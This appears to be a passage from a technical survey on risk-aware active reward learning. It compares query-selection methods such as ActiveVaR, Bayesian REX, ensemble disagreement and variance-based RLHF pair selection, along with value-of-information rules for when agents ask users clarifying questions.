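A robot that maximises the expected value of information would ask the leading question. One that maximises information gain would ask the neutral question, which scores 0.33 bits against 0.19 because the answer to the leading question is easier to predict. ActiveVaR scores both wordings the same, because it uses the lawn's risk before the answer. The risk it calculates afterwards would also be zero with either wording. In this example, risk-aware selection gives less protection than information gain, although it doesn't actively seek the wrong answer as a value-maximising robot would.

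The robot can avoid this problem by treating the answer as evidence and modeling how the wording affects what the person says. After a "yes" to the leading question, the chance of a new lawn is still $0.03/0.97 \approx 3.1\%$. That is too high for crossing to be worthwhile on average, so the leading question has no value and the robot asks the neutral one. A learner that can't model its influence this precisely could use the "counterfactual" method proposed by Armstrong and colleagues, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the child could commit to the answer the mother would have given if asked first, whichever parent the child then asks.

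## Do these methods work with neural reward models and language models?

Most tests of risk-aware selection so far have used small grids, where a learner can check every state and plan for every sampled reward. Neither is practical when the reward is a neural network that scores video frames or text. ActiveVaR needs the best policy for each sampled reward to calculate regret, and finding each one can take hours or days. There are also too many states to list. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens.

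Sampling the posterior also becomes too slow, because each step of the usual random walk has to find the optimal values for a new candidate reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single sample takes more than ten hours of training for an Atari video game. At ten hours per step, a learner that needs about 1,180 steps to collect the 59 nearly independent samples for a basic VaR bound would wait about 16 months.

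### Sampling only the last layer

Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids this planning by learning from comparisons between recorded trajectories. The probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ is

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_j))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_i)) + \exp(\beta R(\tau_j))}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory. The formula for demonstrated actions contains $Q_R^*$, which requires solving the whole task. This one needs only two sums. But a neural network has far too many weights for a random walk to explore, so Bayesian REX samples only those in the last layer:

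1. Train a network on the recordings so that its second-to-last layer turns each game screen $s$ into 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. The training tasks include predicting the player's action, the next screen and the ranking of the trajectories.
2. Freeze these layers. The reward is now a weighted sum, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$.
3. Add up the features along each trajectory once and store the totals.
4. Run the random walk over the 64 weights in $w$. Each step needs only a few multiplications with the stored totals.
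5. To evaluate a policy, run it, average its feature totals and reuse them for every sampled $w$, as ActiveVaR does.

With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

The drawback of this speed is that all the samples share the same frozen features, so anything these leave out is missing from every candidate reward. Ordinary Bayesian IRL is feasible on small grids, and there it did significantly better than Bayesian REX when both had more than five optimal demonstrations. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were suboptimal but ranked.

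Ensembles and dropout are two simpler ways to estimate uncertainty. For an ensemble, the learner trains several networks on the same answers from different random starting weights and treats each one as a sampled reward. With dropout, it trains one network and randomly switches off some of its units for each prediction, so repeated predictions differ.

A small ensemble is especially likely to miss a rare danger. If a danger has a probability of 6%, five independent samples would all miss it 73% of the time. Networks trained on the same answers may also agree more than independent samples would.

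### Measuring risk in Atari games

Bayesian REX makes a form of VaR practical by using a policy's return instead of its regret. It calculates the 5th percentile of each policy's return over the sampled rewards, which doesn't require finding the best policy for each reward.

In the game Beam Rider, this exposed a policy that did nothing. The learned reward gave small positive scores for staying alive, so the idle policy had a higher average return (102.5) than the best of four partly trained players (57.6). But the idle policy's 5th percentile return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that player.

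The results for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, were less clear:

| Policy | Average return | 5th percentile | Average after two more rankings | 5th percentile after two more rankings | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained player | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 41 |
| MAP policy | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |
| Never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

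The MAP policy was the best, but at first it looked by far the riskiest. Brown and colleagues suggest this was because the best demonstration scored only 32 points, so the learner had no evidence about a policy that reached the upper bricks. The policy that never released the ball scored nothing, yet it looked almost safe. Like leaving the potted plants dry, this looks safe only when the learner measures return instead of regret.

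The team then added one trajectory from each of these two policies, ranking the first above all the demonstrations and the second below them. This corrected both estimates. Asking about the MAP policy because it looks risky is close to an ActiveVaR critique query, so the result suggests that such queries can help with neural rewards. But the team picked the two trajectories themselves and didn't compare them with other choices.

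### Disagreement or information gain?

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) is the clearest early comparison of criteria for selecting questions with neural reward models. The learner chose pairs of clips from existing recordings, so it didn't have to act in the environment to ask questions. Uncertainty was estimated with ensembles or dropout, and pairs were chosen by information gain or by disagreement. If a share $p$ of the networks predicts that the first clip will be preferred, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$.

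They first found that many standard benchmarks can't test reward learning, because a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere did about as well as one trained with the true reward. The table shows the five tasks they selected because the reward mattered. A score of 100 matches a policy trained with the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
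|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Shin and his co-authors conclude that ensemble disagreement is the best choice and beats random pairs on all five tasks, but in their results random pairs scored higher on merging traffic. Each score is an average of only three runs. The evidence against dropout is more consistent, since dropout did worse than random pairs in nine of the ten comparisons.

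Disagreement's strong performance is surprising, because counting votes ignores how close a comparison is. Suppose half the networks give the first clip a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%. The clips are nearly equal, but the votes split evenly, so disagreement reaches its maximum of 0.25 while the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits. If the networks gave 90% and 10% instead, disagreement would still be 0.25, but the information gain would be 0.53 bits. The benchmark probably hid this weakness, because its simulated labels were always correct, however close the comparison.

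### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. The language model is therefore the policy, and each pair of responses is a comparison query.

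*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing which pairs to compare as an experimental design problem. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the most informative pairs differ a lot in their features but still have hard-to-predict answers. For deep networks this is only an approximation, and the review notes that its quality is not yet well understood.

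The largest reported saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, fine-tuned a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all on top of one shared large network, estimated the probability that one response would beat the other. The learner then asked about the pair for which these estimates varied most:

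$$\max_{y,\,y'}\; \text{Var}_i\left[P_i(y \succ y')\right]$$

This criterion scores a pair of responses by how informative comparing them would be. Because it uses probabilities rather than votes, it gives a low score to two responses that are practically the same. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

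With fewer than 20,000 labels, this learner matched standard offline RLHF with 200,000. Choosing better questions explains only part of this tenfold reduction, because the offline version collected every comparison from the original model before any training. A fairer control also updated both models as the answers arrived, but picked two of the 16 responses at random. Choosing by variance beat this control as well, but by a smaller margin.

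Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, far beyond the range of their data. A simulator, which was a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, both provided the labels and judged the final responses. The experiment therefore shows that the learner adapted efficiently to the simulator's preferences, but people's answers could be less consistent.

### When the most informative pair is a poor training example

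In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), uncertainty was a poor guide to choosing response pairs. Thirty language models wrote responses to each prompt. The team used nine methods to choose pairs of these responses, and another language model judged most of the pairs. The team then used each set of pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune the eight-billion-parameter model Tulu 3. For fine-tuning, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a reward model.

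| How the method chose a pair | Improvement of the language model | Improvement of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best response by a worst-case bound, and a close rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| One response that could be the best, one that could be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
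| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The language model performed worse when trained on the most uncertain comparisons than on random ones. The reward model did slightly better with the uncertain comparisons, but by less than 0.02, which the team treats as insignificant. The last two methods, which look for pairs with a large gap in quality, did much better. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

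The likely reason is that DPO trains the language model directly on each pair, whereas an IRL learner uses the answer to update its beliefs about the reward and then plans separately. DPO makes the model more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the other. If both responses are excellent, the label may resolve real uncertainty, but the model learns little from imitating one and avoiding the other. The two gap-based methods therefore target the trained model's expected performance rather than information or bad outcomes.

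A much simpler rule did slightly better still for fine-tuning. It always paired responses from a large and a small model in the same family and assumed the large model's response was better, so it needed no labels. With this rule, the language model improved by 0.137, but the reward model improved by only 0.100. The rule also did much worse with two other training methods, while the gap-based methods remained among the best.

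Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also favoured large gaps but found no consistent advantage over random selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using language models and reward models as judges. Their method first selected the prompts where the model's responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

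Two differences from *ActiveUltraFeedback* may explain this. The candidate responses all came from the model being trained, so they probably differed less in quality than responses from 30 different models. The entropy of a model's responses is also a poor measure of uncertainty about the reward. A request for a poem has many good answers, so its entropy is high even if no uncertainty remains about what the person likes. The action-entropy learner had the same problem in the jail.

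Active selection seemed to prevent some very bad training runs. When the team trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge. The standard deviations were larger than these averages, at 15.9 and 14.1, because some runs collapsed and others did not. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models. A developer who can repeat a failed run may still prefer random selection, but one who cares about the worst case could reasonably choose active selection, though it is slower, for a fragile model like Gemma-2B.

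### Why regret is hard to measure for a language model

These studies did not use VaR, CVaR or minimax regret of the language model's own policy to choose what to label, and there seems to be no published test of such a criterion at this scale. Some methods use similar terms for other things. The worst-case bound in *ActiveUltraFeedback* helps find a reliably good response, not a prompt where the model might do harm. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) discusses earlier criteria with worst-case guarantees, but those guarantees concern how many labels the hardest learning problem would need. In 2025, Belakaria and colleagues proposed a criterion based on the Sharpe ratio, which in finance divides an average gain by its variability. That ratio treats unexpectedly good and bad results alike, so it does not measure the bad tail.

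Other recent work is closer to expected value. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) directs questions to the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy, much as Lindner and colleagues did in 2021. Li and Yan prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) adds a bonus for uncertain responses that might be very good. This is the opposite of caution, but it may be useful while a model is in training and nobody acts on its responses.

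*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR in fine-tuning itself, to train a single model whose level of caution the user can adjust afterwards. Here CVaR affects the model's responses, but not the choice of questions about the reward. The paper leaves open how users should choose $\alpha$ and notes that the reward models that produce its scores are imperfect.

An exact regret quantile would require fine-tuning a separate language model for every sampled reward, just to find out how well the best policy could do. Even for a single prompt, the learner would have to search all $10^{500}$ responses. A cheaper approximation compares the model's response $\hat y$ with the best of $K$ sampled alternatives under each sampled reward $r_i$:

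$$\hat Z_i(x) = \max_{k \le K} r_i(x, y_k) - r_i(x, \hat y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and the alternatives should include $\hat y$ itself. The learner could sort these values and take the 0.95-quantile, as ActiveVaR does. With the 16 responses and 100 networks that Asghari and colleagues use, the learner would already have 1,600 scores for each prompt, so this would add negligible computation.

The approximation underestimates regret when the samples omit a response that is much better than the others. A response that the model writes once in 100 attempts is missing from 16 samples 85% of the time. The 100 networks also share most of their layers, so they may all fail to detect the same danger. The published methods avoid the problem by using substitutes, such as the variance of predicted choices or the 5th percentile of return in Bayesian REX.

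### When an agent should ask before acting

A language model can also ask questions after training, when a user gives it a vague request. Recent benchmarks suggest that models do this too rarely. A coding agent told to "clean up" a dataset, for example, may delete every row with a missing value without asking. *ClarEval* (2026) finds that silently assuming one interpretation is the most common failure when agents have a single turn to respond. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation, and agents tended to invent missing details.

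*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could often identify an ambiguous question but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made them ask even less often, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected value of information to decide when to ask the user a question. Its method, REVOIR, replaces the posterior with a short list of possible intentions, which a language model proposes and weights, and replaces the optimal policy with the best of $K$ proposed actions. For each candidate question, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates the value of the best action after the update. It asks only if this value, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value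 of acting now.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the incomplete rows deleted and a 30% chance that the user wants the gaps filled in. The right action is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs 1:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete the rows, with no chance of correction | 7 |
| Ask first | 9 |
| Delete the rows, and let the user correct a mistake at a cost of 1 | 9.7 |

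The agent should ask before taking an action that can't be undone, but it can act without asking if the user can easily undo the action. For example, it should ask first if the action might delete the only copy of the data.

On ADAPT, a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences while asking roughly a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked, which suggests that part of the improvement came from choosing better actions, not only better questions. It did better than choosing questions by information gain as well. Models that relied on general reasoning asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models simulated the users in these tests, though the agent's own model of the user differed from the simulator.

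REVOIR targets expected performance, so it can fail to account for a rare disaster, as the garden robot did with EVOI. Its list of intentions may be too short to include unlikely ones. Its reward for reaching a goal is also never negative, so a designer can make a harmful action worse than doing nothing only by assigning a positive reward to doing nothing.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule that weighs the stakes of a decision against the user's effort. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility when the effort of answering counted heavily. This rule also maximises an average.

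*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) comes closest to measuring questions by risk. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, an agent has to make a plan from incomplete records and can ask a person for the missing facts. The value of a fact is the regret that could result if the agent never learns it. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate this regret by finding the best plan with and without the fact. The benchmark uses these values to assess questions the agent has already asked. An agent could use the same calculation to choose its questions, but only for decisions it can write in a form a solver accepts, and only for missing facts it knows to consider.
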